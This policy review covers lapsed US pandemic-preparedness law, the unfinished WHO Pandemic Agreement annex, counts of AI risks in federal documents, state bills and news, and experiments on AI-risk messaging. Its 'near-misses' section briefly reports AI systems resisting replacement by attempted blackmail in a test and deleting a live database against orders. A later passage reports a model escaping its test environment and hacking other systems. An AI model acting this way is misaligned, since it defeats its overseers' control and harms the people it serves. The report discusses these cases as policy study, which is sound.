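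In March 2025 the Trump administration cancelled more than $12 billion in grants left over from the pandemic, including money for disease surveillance and laboratories. The health department said it would no longer spend on "a non-existent pandemic that Americans moved on from years ago". Some states sued, and a judge blocked the cuts in those states. By May 2026 the department had ended 444 CDC grants with $5.78 billion still unspent.

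The administration also proposed cutting the health department grant by 52%, according to the *Friday Letter*, a newsletter from ASPPH, the association of public health schools. Congress rejected most of the administration's proposed cuts, and the CDC's total preparedness funding fell only from $938 million to $913 million in the 2026 budget. But Trust for America's Health's *Chronic Underinvestment and Recent Disruptions Have Weakened U.S. Public Health System* (2026) reports that by May the agency had about 28% fewer staff than in late 2024, a decline that the appropriations mostly did not reflect.

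PAHPA itself has been overdue for renewal since September 2023. Congress renewed it in 2013 and 2019, each time with recent outbreaks in mind. The 2013 renewal added measures for children, whom the 2009 flu had hit hardest, and the 2019 one added infectious disease programmes after Ebola and Zika. The third attempt, after the worst pandemic in a century, failed. Axios (2024) attributed the delay to disagreements, notably over drug shortages, and repeated government funding deadlines.

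In December 2024, negotiators put the renewal of the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act (PAHPA) into a stopgap spending bill, much as their predecessors had done with the PREVENT Pandemics Act. They removed it when President-elect Trump's transition team objected to the size of the package (Murphy, 2026, *The Future of PAHPA and National Public Health Preparedness*). Low-profile measures can become law as part of a must-pass bill, but they are also the easiest to cut when negotiators need to shrink it.

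The lapse did less damage than one might expect, because most of the expired provisions only authorised spending, and Congress kept funding several of the programmes anyway. It did lose its regular occasion to review them. On 24 November 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Neal Dunn, a Republican, introduced a new renewal bill. "We can't keep waiting for the next crisis to get ready," Trahan says in *Trahan Dunn Introduce The Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2026). Dunn argued for it by citing current concerns, including new Ebola strains and Iran's nuclear ambitions.

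Part of the difficulty is that nobody knows how prepared the United States is. The health department lists 15 skills that a public health system needs in an emergency and four that health care needs. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2026), an audit for Congress, found that the department does not collect information on which places have them. Outside rankings have not helped much either. The Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first in the world in October 2019, shortly before the COVID-19 pandemic.

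### The WHO Pandemic Agreement

The WHO estimates that COVID-19 killed about 15 million people, directly or indirectly, in 2020 and 2021. A toll that large should have held governments' attention if deaths alone could do so. Member states began work on a treaty in December 2021, and the World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body, adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. In the committee vote the day before, 124 countries voted in favour, none voted against, and 11 abstained. The United States had left the talks in January 2025.

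The agreement is not yet in force. Countries cannot sign it until they settle an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing, and 60 must then ratify it. Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In return, participating manufacturers would make 20% of their pandemic vaccines, drugs and tests available to the WHO as they produced them, donating at least half of that.

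The dispute over sharing virus samples goes back to 2007, when Indonesia stopped sending H5N1 bird flu samples abroad, complaining that foreign companies would use them to make vaccines Indonesians could not afford. A 2011 WHO agreement settled the dispute, but only for influenza.

Governments missed their first deadline for the annex, and in May 2026 gave themselves another year. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) compares the two models they were considering by July. The African countries want pathogen materials and raw data to stay under the control of the countries that provide them, and they want companies to sign binding contracts early. The European Union wants to link existing laboratories and databases under common rules, with more flexible access. It fears that strict terms from the first stage of research would slow the work and drive companies to get their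 data elsewhere.

*WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that by the autumn some delegations saw no reason to rush. Anne-Claire Amprou, the French diplomat who co-chaired the earlier talks, disagreed, saying that a long negotiation loses the people who were there at the beginning (Health Policy Watch, *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum*, 2026). She was due to return as co-chair in November. The latest round ended on 13 November with the annex unfinished, and governments recommitted to the May 2027 target.

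Negotiators have met repeatedly but disagree over who gets what, which more attention might not resolve, so neglect is too simple an explanation. Two years between an agreement and its working rules would also be quicker than the ozone talks, which took two and a half years to get from the Vienna Convention to the Montreal Protocol. But the ozone negotiators moved towards stronger measures as the evidence mounted, whereas the pandemic talks are getting harder with time. Countries that went without vaccine in 2021 still have a reason to insist on contracts, while countries that had plenty feel less need each year to concede them.

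### AI's near-misses

Several AI incidents from 2025 could serve the same role as the small outbreaks in Asia. In May, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4, in a fictional scenario, had tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. In July, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database after he had told it to change nothing. In November, Anthropic said that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to do most of the work in a spying campaign against about thirty organisations.

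The blackmail test is closest to what people mean by loss of control, but it is the easiest to dismiss because the testers wrote the scenario. The database incident was real, but the harm was small and the company recovered the data. The hacking is the most serious of the three, but people directed it. A better match for a bird flu case would be an AI system that got past its restrictions outside any test, did some damage, and stopped only because somebody happened to notice. One such incident might not be enough to persuade people, since bird flu became persuasive through a series of confirmed cases, and AI incidents have no agreed count. The gradual loss of human influence would not produce any such incident.

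AI also has no past disaster like the 1918 flu from which planners can extrapolate, so campaigners have compared it to other threats. In 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The comparison conveys the scale of the risk they fear, but a legislator can accept that pandemics are terrible without believing that AI is comparably dangerous.

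Bird flu money was also easy to vote for because of who received it. About 70% of Bush's request was for vaccines and drugs, so the companies involved stood to gain and taxpayers bore the cost, which Wilson would call client politics. Public money for cyber defence or AI model testing could attract similar support, but a limit on what AI companies may build would not, and the flu case is no evidence that Congress would pass one early.

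People who warn about AI run the same risk that Sencer did. Some have named dates, as Coxon did with the end of the decade. If nothing has happened by 2030, opponents will quote him. A warning of a one-in-ten chance is not wrong just because the event does not happen, but the public judged the 1976 campaign by the pandemic that never arrived. Warnings are most likely to stay credible through a decade without a disaster if they state a probability and ask for measures that would be worth having anyway, as faster vaccine production was in 2009.

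## Counting attention: AI risks in policy documents, bills and news

Several research groups have counted how often different AI risks come up in government documents, bills and news stories. Their counts are the most direct evidence on whether concrete harms get more attention than diffuse ones, but two reasonable ways of categorizing the risks can give very different results for the same documents.

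### Federal strategy documents, 2016 to 2020

Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, analysed 63 documents, most of them from executive agencies, that the US government had listed as its key strategic documents on AI. He labelled more than 4,100 paragraphs across about 2,300 pages, using Kingdon's categories of focusing events, indicators, problems and solutions. He classed economic growth, military strength and technical progress as "traditional" concerns, and social and ethical matters such as fairness and human rights as "transformative" ones. He put topics such as privacy and trust in a hybrid group because agencies often wanted them in order to speed up adoption.

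Ethics appeared in 57 of the 63 documents, but rarely in any detail. Innovation appeared in 59 and was the leading theme in 40, compared with 12 for ethics. Five problems that Schiff classed as transformative (bias, inequality, human rights, vulnerable groups, and the alignment of AI with human values) made up about 16% of all the problems he counted. The most common problem was that the country might fail to realise AI's benefits.

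The documents drew even less on incidents. Only ten mentioned a protest, scandal or disaster, while 40 mentioned a traditional event such as a technical advance or a move by a rival country. Newspapers had covered wrongful arrests caused by facial recognition and crashes of self-driving cars, but agencies hardly referred to them, or to Stephen Hawking's and Elon Musk's public warnings about AI. Stix and Maas credit incidents with several early policy shifts, while Schiff interprets his results as a sign that incidents had limited influence. Both could be right, since a study of federal strategy would miss the British and Californian examples that Stix and Maas cite.

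Schiff did all the coding himself, so nobody knows how far a second reader would have agreed. He classed expert warnings as traditional events, which matters for catastrophic risk because a paragraph about Hawking's fears would have added to the 96% of events in that category.

His explanation draws on Kingdon's point that ideas survive among specialists when they seem workable and acceptable. Engineers can offer technical fixes for privacy or bias, but not for inequality. The documents often called for retraining workers, but almost none proposed changes to taxes or the social safety net. Structural risks from AI also lack a technical fix.

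### Does Congress follow the public?

If members of Congress take up what the public is already discussing, growing public concern about a slow risk should eventually reach them. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, tested whether they do, using weekly counts from 2017 to 2019. He collected 4.9 million tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles, and used keyword lists to identify those about innovation, ethics or competition with other countries. He compared the series in pairs, allowing for trends and for the tendency of attention to persist, and then analyzed them all together with the kind of model Liu and colleagues had used for climate change.

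Congress seemed to follow the public in tweeting about AI. In weeks when public tweeting was one standard deviation higher, members posted about 1.5 more tweets on AI than their usual 6.7, a rise of 22%. When congressional tweeting was one standard deviation higher, public tweets rose by only about 2%.

| Subject of the tweets | Rise in congressional tweets when public tweets rise by one standard deviation | Statistically significant? |
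|---|---|---|
| All AI | 22% | Yes |
| Innovation | 20% | Yes |
| Ethics | 13% | No |
| International competition | 4% | No |

Schiff concludes that the public has no special influence over attention to AI ethics, but the figures support a weaker conclusion. Members posted only about two tweets a week on ethics, so even a real effect would have been hard to detect, and 13% is not very far from 20%. People who tweet with #AI are also a poor stand-in for the public, since many presumably work in technology or follow it closely. Only about 5% of their tweets touched on ethics.

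In the same three years, the share of Congress's tweets about AI that concerned ethics rose from almost zero to about half. Among public tweets, that share rose only from 5 or 6% to 8%, so members must have gotten their interest in ethics mostly from elsewhere. Schiff's data end three years before ChatGPT, and he had no category for catastrophe.

### Sorting federal documents by risk

The most detailed recent counts combine two projects. The AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA), run by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), collects laws, bills and policies that directly address AI. The MIT AI Risk Repository merges dozens of earlier lists of AI risks into one scheme with 24 categories. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* describes a pilot that compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents. The researchers then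 chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify the rest.

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) used the results for 684 federal documents, both proposed and enacted, whose last major step fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. For each of 24 risks, the model decided whether a document ignored it, mentioned it briefly or covered it well. Good coverage meant setting out specific measures against the risk, usually in a paragraph or more. Here are 12 of the risks.

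| Risk | Documents mentioning it | Documents covering it well |
|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 (49%) | 73 |
| Competitive races between developers or states | 251 (37%) | 41 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 (27%) | 48 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 (18%) | 40 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 (13%) | 37 |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 64 (9%) | 16 |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | 38 (6%) | 10 |
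| Exposure to toxic content | 38 (6%) | 17 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 (5%) | 7 |
| Concentration of power and unfair sharing of benefits | 21 (3%) | 1 |
| Devaluation of human effort | 16 (2%) | 0 |
| Interactions between many AI systems | 9 (1%) | 1 |

Structural risks got some of the least attention, much as the agenda theories would predict. Only one document in six years had specific measures against the concentration of power. Catastrophic risks got more. Federal documents mentioned AI pursuing its own goals as often as toxic content, although they gave toxic content good coverage more often. Dangerous capabilities, which include help with weapons and cyberattacks, came up more often than discrimination. So some speculative risks got at least as much federal attention as some concrete harms. Dangerous capabilities probably got more attention because they fall within the ordinary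 work of national security agencies.

The share of attention that goes to each group of risks depends on where one draws the line. Across all 24 categories, the documents made 2,628 mentions, counting each risk once per document. Dangerous capabilities and AI with conflicting goals, the two categories closest to frontier risk, account for 161 of these, or 6%. For structural risk there are at least three defensible answers:

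- Concentration of power, inequality and the devaluation of human effort make up 3% of mentions.
- Adding the loss of human agency, which includes people handing key decisions over to AI, makes it 5%.
- Adding competitive races makes it 15%.

AI races count as structural risks under Zwetsloot and Dafoe's definition because they are about incentives. But most documents that mentioned a race included no detailed measures against it, and the model may have counted some that only expressed concern about losing to China. The 5% figure seems the fairest for people worried about a gradual loss of human influence.

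Hung and colleagues observe that coverage is thinnest for harms that are complicated, arise indirectly, build up over time, or have no clearly responsible party. This is close to Stone's argument about causal stories. They also suggest that coverage may be thin because general laws may already address some of these risks. AGORA mostly leaves out laws that don't address AI directly, so an antitrust case against an AI company would not appear in the table, even though it might do more about concentrated power than a paragraph in a strategy document.

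A mention is also weak evidence of priority, because each document counts once, whatever its importance. The collection includes a section of a flood-forecasting law on hydrology fellowships, which names AI as a possible research subject and counts as much as a major executive order.

The language model made mistakes too. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Risk Subdomain* warns that the model tended to find coverage where a document merely used the language of governance. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* advises against relying on its results for one category, "governance failure". Hung and colleagues nevertheless count that category among the most widely covered. Leaving it out would raise the frontier share only from about 6% to 7%.

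*Most AI governance doesn't govern*, a smaller study, scored 21 governance instruments on 29 risks, from 0 for no mention to 3 for provisions with enforcement. The average was 0.64. Economic and societal risks scored close to zero, and AI companies' own voluntary policies covered frontier risks best. A single author assigned the scores, so they are easy to dispute, but the low marks for slow, social risks agree with the MIT results.

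### State bills and laws

Most American AI legislation comes from the states. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, from the bill-tracking firm MultiState, reports fewer than 200 state AI bills in 2023, over 600 in 2024 and 1,200 in 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025 Supplemental* (2025) found that 685 of 980 bills from 2025 on the National Conference of State Legislatures' list placed no obligation on industry.

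The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025* (2025) sorts that year's bills by subject. Bills on frontier or foundation models (large general-purpose systems) made up 2.9% and bills on "AI safety" 5.4%, so at most about 8% concerned frontier risk. Employment accounted for 9.6%, health for 8.8% and chatbots for 3.8%. None of the categories corresponds to structural risk. Employment comes closest, but it would include bills about bias in hiring software as well as bills about mass job loss.

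Chatbots became the main subject of state AI legislation a year later. Brennen, who directs New York University's Center on Technology Policy, counts over 100 bills on companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, and 14 new laws by 1 July in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026). Six of the laws came from states under full Democratic control and eight from states under full Republican control. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by Engine, a group that represents start-ups, finds that no other category of AI legislation came close. Only a handful of states introduced broad bills on frontier safety, and only Illinois passed one.

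| Subject | Bills introduced | Laws enacted | Rough success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI, 2024 | Over 600 | Nearly 100 | 1 in 6 |
| All AI, 2025 | 1,200 | 159 | 1 in 8 |
| Companion chatbots, 2026 to 1 July | Over 100 | 14 | 1 in 7 |
| Frontier safety, 2026 | A handful | 1 | Too few to say |

The 2025 row combines MultiState's count of bills with Brennen's count of laws, and the two may define an AI bill differently. Even so, chatbot bills seem to have passed at about the same rate as AI bills overall. They produced more laws than other subjects mainly because legislators introduced so many of them. If that is right, the gap between concrete and diffuse risks opens when legislators choose what to write bills about. But the general total includes many bills that set up a task force or fund research, which should be easier to pass. Chatbot bills usually place duties on companies, which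 have reasons to object, so matching the average rate is a stronger result than it appears.

Legislators also had existing laws to copy. Brennen notes that most of the new chatbot laws build on two that California and New York passed in 2025. This gives some support to the prediction that attention becomes law where someone has already worked out a proposal. But both states also passed frontier safety laws in 2025, and far fewer legislators copied those, so having a law to copy was not enough.

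Frontier safety's share of state AI laws depends on which laws are counted. States enacted 159 AI laws in 2025, and two of them, a little over 1%, were frontier laws. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Proposal to Passage* (2026) lists only state laws that affect private developers and users of AI. It counts 27 from 2023 to 2025, of which the two frontier laws make up 7%. A simple count may also undervalue these laws, because a frontier law in any large state affects the same few companies. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) confirms that three states had frontier laws by October. Engine reports that OpenAI expects a few big states to set the standard for everyone else, which a chatbot law in a small state is less likely to do.

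Brennen counts data-centre laws separately. States enacted 28 in the first half of 2026, twice as many as on companion chatbots and almost the same number as a year earlier. For years most data-centre laws offered tax breaks, but many of the new ones control where and how companies build, or protect other customers from higher utility bills.

Congress has produced much less. *Everything You Need to Know About U.S. AI Legislation and Regulation*, a presentation by the law firm FKKS, describes dozens of federal bills on subjects from deepfakes to chatbots, very few of which became law. The only federal law on the Future of Privacy Forum's list for 2023 to 2025 is the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images published without the subject's consent, including deepfakes, a harm whose victims are easier to identify than those of most other AI harms.

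### News and opinion pages

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) compared news coverage of AI in the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, using 31,252 English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4o picked out the articles that reported effects of AI and summarised the harmful ones, which left 12,385 articles. It then sorted the harms into the seven broad groups of the MIT scheme. On 300 examples that the researchers had sorted by hand, it scored 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement.

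In American outlets, 37% of these articles reported a socioeconomic or environmental harm, 31% reported malicious use, and about 20% reported a failure of AI safety. Socioeconomic and environmental harm was also the largest category in South Africa, at 45%, but reached only 25% in Israel. Across all six countries, the smallest category, at about 9%, was harm from how people interact with AI, which includes over-reliance and the loss of human agency.

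So journalists seem to write often about the social harms that federal documents mostly leave out. The comparison is limited, though, because the news researchers used only the seven broad groups. Their socioeconomic group combines the concentration of power with job losses and data centres' electricity use, and their safety group combines human extinction with chatbots whose safeguards are easy to break. An article about a laid-off illustrator and one about the decline of democracy would both count as socioeconomic, and newspapers probably print more of the first kind.

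Right-wing American outlets reported socioeconomic harms in 26% of their articles, against 37% on the left and 40% on the centre-right. They wrote more about malicious use and about discrimination, which often meant bias against conservatives. In the researchers' examples of safety coverage, left-wing outlets wrote about unreliable systems, while right-wing outlets wrote about mass harm, extinction and losing control of civilisation. The researchers did not count how often each theme came up, and the right-wing sample was only about 460 articles. The examples still hint that extinction risk had an audience on the American right well before September 2026.

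The researchers could use only the articles they could open without a subscription, about one in six of those they had found. Specialist and financial newspapers often charge readers, and they may publish the longer discussions of structural risk.

In the Swedish study *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues searched leading newspapers for opinion pieces on AI published from 2000 to October 2023. They found 318, of which 74 were actually about AI. Three native speakers divided these up and recorded whether each piece's core argument concerned a concrete, current risk, a hypothetical or existential risk, or no risk.

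| Main argument | Pieces | By academics | By politicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term risk | 31 | 14 | 3 |
| Long-term risk | 11 | 8 | 0 |
| No risk | 32 | 9 | 9 |

No politician or computer scientist wrote about long-term risk, and most politicians who wrote about AI did not argue about risk. The eleven pieces on long-term risk came mainly from mathematicians, economists and philosophers, and one mathematician wrote four of them. A debate this small can change when one person loses interest or finds a new ally.

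Pieces on both kinds of risk became more frequent after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, as one would expect if interest in AI raises attention to all of its risks, though pieces on short-term risk increased more. But the definitions leave out the case that matters most for structural risk. A column arguing that automation will slowly weaken citizens' bargaining power is not about a current problem or quite about an existential one, so the coder would have had to guess. Only one person coded each piece, so there is no measure of how often two coders would have disagreed.

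### Looking for crowding out in the totals

A small or falling share does not prove crowding out. Suppose legislators had introduced 10 frontier bills out of 200 AI bills in 2023, and 36 out of 1,200 in 2025. The share would have fallen from 5% to 3% while the number of frontier bills more than tripled. Testing for crowding out means checking whether attention to one risk fell when attention to another rose, and whether anything else could explain the pattern.

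Brennen's totals allow a rough comparison. By 1 July, states had enacted 121 AI laws in 2025 and 109 in 2026. At most two of the 2025 laws were about companion chatbots, compared with 14 of the 2026 laws. The number of other AI laws therefore fell by about a fifth, from at least 119 to 95. A new subject took up a larger share of a total that did not grow, as one would expect if legislatures can pass only a limited number of AI laws a year.

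The laws that lost ground were not mainly about diffuse or distant risks, though. Brennen describes a near-total collapse of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination, a harm that people already suffer, and Colorado cut back its pioneering law. States passed two broad frontier laws in 2025 and one in 2026, which is too few to call a trend. A state needs only one such law, and the two most willing states had already passed theirs in 2025.

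Federal pressure is another possible explanation. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that he considered burdensome, but the order listed child safety and data centres among the subjects that federal preemption should leave alone. States then passed many laws on both subjects. By July 2026, 29 states had enacted an AI law, down from 39 a year earlier. Brennen thinks the order may have steered legislators, but that both subjects would have attracted attention anyway. Totals for two years cannot separate the effect of the federal threat from that of limited time.

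Congress would be a better test, because the warnings of September 2026 were sudden and their date is known. Nobody seems to have published a count of how often members mentioned superintelligence or extinction before and after the warnings. *Who sets the AI Agenda*, a study presented at a conference in April 2026, used software to find the main themes in presidential speeches and congressional records on AI, but it predates the warnings.

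Counting mentions of "extinction" and "superintelligence" in Congress per sitting day would be more informative than monthly totals, because members usually spend much of October in an election year campaigning. The count would also need to exclude irrelevant uses, such as "extinction" in speeches about wildlife and "superintelligence" in the name of a laboratory at Meta. Hearings should be counted separately, since they take up scarce committee time, whereas a member can put a statement in the Congressional Record with little effort. It would be useful to compare the results with mentions of chatbots, deepfakes and electricity bills on the same days. If those fell while talk of extinction rose, that would be the first real evidence from Congress that doomsday warnings distract from present harms, as some people complain.

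## Experiments: how risk messages move the public and legislators

Counts of bills and articles can show attention to two AI risks rising or falling together, but they can't show that one change caused the other. Experiments can test for causes on a small scale by randomly assigning people to read different messages. If the groups' answers then differ by more than chance would explain, the messages probably caused the difference.

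### Does talk of extinction dull concern about present harms?

In 2023 the journal *Nature* ran an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether talk of AI doom draws people's attention away from present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, and nobody took part twice. They registered their hypotheses beforehand, which makes selective reporting harder.

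One group read the headlines and opening lines of five articles about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read the same for five articles about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third for five about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing similar across topics.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In February they rated AI's "capability", meaning how likely AI was to cause or be able to cause a given harm. Hoes and Gilardi decided that this question mixed up two things, so in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be if it happened. In June they asked all three questions. The table compares people who read about existential risk with the control group.

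| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Clear of chance after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
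| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | Just short |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses. At the usual 5% threshold, three or four would pass by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

Nine of the ten changes are increases. The exception, a fall of 0.42 points in May in how serious people thought immediate harms would be, is the only result here that supports the distraction complaint. Its corrected p-value was 0.051, too close to the 0.05 cut-off to justify dismissing it. The June experiment is a better reason for doubt. It had more participants, each of whom rated every statement instead of one from each category, and the rating rose slightly. Calculations from the published figures show that the true effect in June was probably between a fall of 0.2 and a rise of 0.4 on the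 ten-point scale. A large distraction effect is therefore unlikely, but a slight one is possible.

Whatever they had read, participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, but they rated the two about equally serious if they happened. The likelihood question covered only the next ten years. Someone who expected a catastrophe in 2050 would have given it a low rating, so the answers are not clear evidence that people dismiss long-horizon risks.

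### Whether worries about AI compete

The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* calls this the obvious thing to expect, since telling people about a new danger of something does not usually make its other dangers seem smaller. The post also quotes Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for his scepticism about claims made for AI, who says he was wrong about the distraction argument and had changed his mind more than a year before the paper appeared.

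Narayanan separates distraction among individuals, which Hoes and Gilardi studied, from distraction among the advocacy coalitions that influence policy. He doesn't think the evidence supports the second kind either. He says that after President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which covered discrimination and privacy as well as dangerous capabilities, safety and ethics groups often benefited from each other's work despite their reluctance to cooperate. This example may not apply to legislatures, because a committee chair has to choose among bills, while an executive order can cover as many topics as its drafters like.

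Others think the question is still open. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, contrasts the Zurich result with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas make documented harms less visible. Both could be right, because a survey respondent can rate every risk as serious, but a funder or regulator who hires a specialist in one risk has less money for the others.

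People can also damage each other's causes by association, even when they aren't competing for attention, and more floor time would not fix that. According to the blog post, hostility to AI ethics had made the word "safety" unwelcome in the Trump administration and to many in Congress, so officials who might have listened to a warning about loss of control would not hear it out.

Remedies can conflict too, which may be a more lasting problem for long-horizon risks. Someone who fears loss of control may want very few organisations to be allowed to build advanced AI, which someone who fears the concentration of power may see as the danger itself. The writer finds little such conflict between addressing present harms and preventing extinction, but a good deal between addressing different catastrophic risks, where a solution to one can make another worse.

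Hoes and Gilardi tested the complaint that talk of existential risks distracts people from present harms. As a reader noted under the blog post, their result does not show that concern about present harms leaves concern about extinction intact. Their paper concentrates on the original complaint, but their public data could be used to test the reverse, because one group read only about immediate harms and then rated existential risks. Even that test would cover only individuals, and a survey of the public cannot show whether concrete harms use up legislators' time.

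### Which messages people say would move them

Campaigns need people to act as well as worry. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans in October 2025 which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each of which showed four randomly chosen messages and asked for the most and least compelling. Each message appeared about 3,500 times in total. Because respondents had to choose between messages, they could not rate them all highly.

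Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Weapons of mass destruction scored modestly, inequality and mental health scored lower, and extinction came last. Extinction was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, although 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth. The messages about children scored similarly to one another, but one unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the mental-health average. With three messages per theme, a single badly written one can noticeably lower a theme's average.

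The method ranks messages, so one has to come last even if every message would move people a little. It also relies on people predicting their own behaviour, and the focus groups gave a reason to doubt those predictions. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to their own jobs with politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain.

Trippenbach and his co-authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns to raise public concern about AI, the campaign agency Blue State, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They are advocates who want rules against catastrophic risk. The low score for extinction is more believable because it does little to help their cause, but it does support the strategy they recommend.

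They offer three psychological explanations for it: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage poorly with dangers outside their own experience. They acknowledge that they borrowed these ideas from other fields and have no direct evidence that the ideas apply to AI. Search data fit the third explanation best. Worldwide Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the 2023 extinction statement and Bletchley Park summit, then rose in August 2025 with news coverage of the suicide of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old Californian who had confided in a chatbot.

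A British trial gave a similar result for extinction and a different one for jobs. In March 2026, Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, had 3,467 British adults read about different AI harms and measured their willingness to act, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a forum post by a technology entrepreneur. Environmental harms scored 100 on the lab's index, job loss 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14. The index seems to be relative, so 14 does not mean that 14% of readers would act. The research was also meant to inform campaigns, since the lab had offered to advise at least two AI advocacy organisations in its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*.

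The entrepreneur also compares two campaigns from outside the survey. In February 2026, about 300 people marched in London with PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk, in what the entrepreneur calls its biggest protest yet. A petition against a data centre in one small Pennsylvania town drew over 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. The two figures are hard to compare because marching takes far more effort than signing a petition and the petitioners had only one planning decision to defeat.

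A harm may not need to have happened to be compelling, as long as it has a victim. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an earlier study of AI stories by the same researchers. People found the story about a person harmed by a nerve agent that an AI had designed most compelling. It was the only story set in an imagined future; the others came from news reports. This suggests that advocates can illustrate sudden catastrophe through an individual victim.

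Campaigners have begun to combine present and future harms in a single story. In July and August 2026, the messaging firm Engagious played arguments about AI to groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes a narrative that worked with all the groups. The narrative starts with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children. It then describes an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which an OpenAI model escaped its closed test environment and hacked other systems. It ends with future catastrophe. A few focus groups cannot show that this order works better than another, but before 2026 advocates had no comparable event to connect present harms to future ones.

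### From everyday worries to structural rules

Trippenbach and colleagues want to win rules against catastrophic AI risk by campaigning on the harms people already care about. They argue that public anger over a chatbot that encouraged a suicide raises AI's salience, the weight people give it relative to other issues, which gives legislators a reason to act despite industry opposition. If campaigners direct that pressure towards testing before release, independent audits, liability and whistleblower protection, the resulting institutions can later deal with more dangerous systems. Their precedent is environmental policy, in which separate worries about air, wildlife and energy merged into one lasting agenda.

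A remedy may fit only the harm that prompted it. Trippenbach and his co-authors acknowledge that public pressure could stop at age limits and parental controls, which calm people down without creating any wider capacity to regulate, and that companies could portray the campaign as a moral panic. The reader who commented on the complements post goes further, arguing that anyone who believes the real problem is biased or addictive AI will look for a clever fix to that problem. On this view, they may then accept companies continuing to build more powerful systems as long as that fault does not reappear.

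How much this matters depends on which remedy a legislature chooses. The judgements below are rough.

| Remedy for harm from chatbots | Would it help against loss of control? | Would it help against a gradual loss of human influence? |
|---|---|---|
| Age limits and parental controls | No | Hardly |
| Liability for injuries | Somewhat, though no lawsuit follows an irreversible catastrophe | Little, since no single company is at fault |
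| Testing before release | Yes, if the tests cover dangerous capabilities | Little, since every product could pass |
| Reporting of incidents | Yes, if companies must report near-misses | Little, since there may be no incidents |

Some of these remedies would also help with sudden catastrophe, but none does much about slow structural change. Worry about jobs is a more promising starting point for the latter, since it raises questions about taxes, bargaining rights and who benefits from automation. Jobs did best in the American test, but the focus groups saw retraining as a private responsibility, and that view would have to change first.

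The entrepreneur's main example of a narrow harm leading to a broad law is the UK's Online Safety Act. After the death of Molly Russell, a teenager who had seen harmful material on Instagram, coverage moved from bad content to platform design. The Act that followed gave a regulator wide powers, which the government has since extended to cover AI chatbots. This is good evidence that such a law can expand, but it expanded to other online harms and does not require anyone to test a frontier model for loss of control. In the last part of *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, the entrepreneur calls the step to frontier rules unproven and the claim most worth testing.

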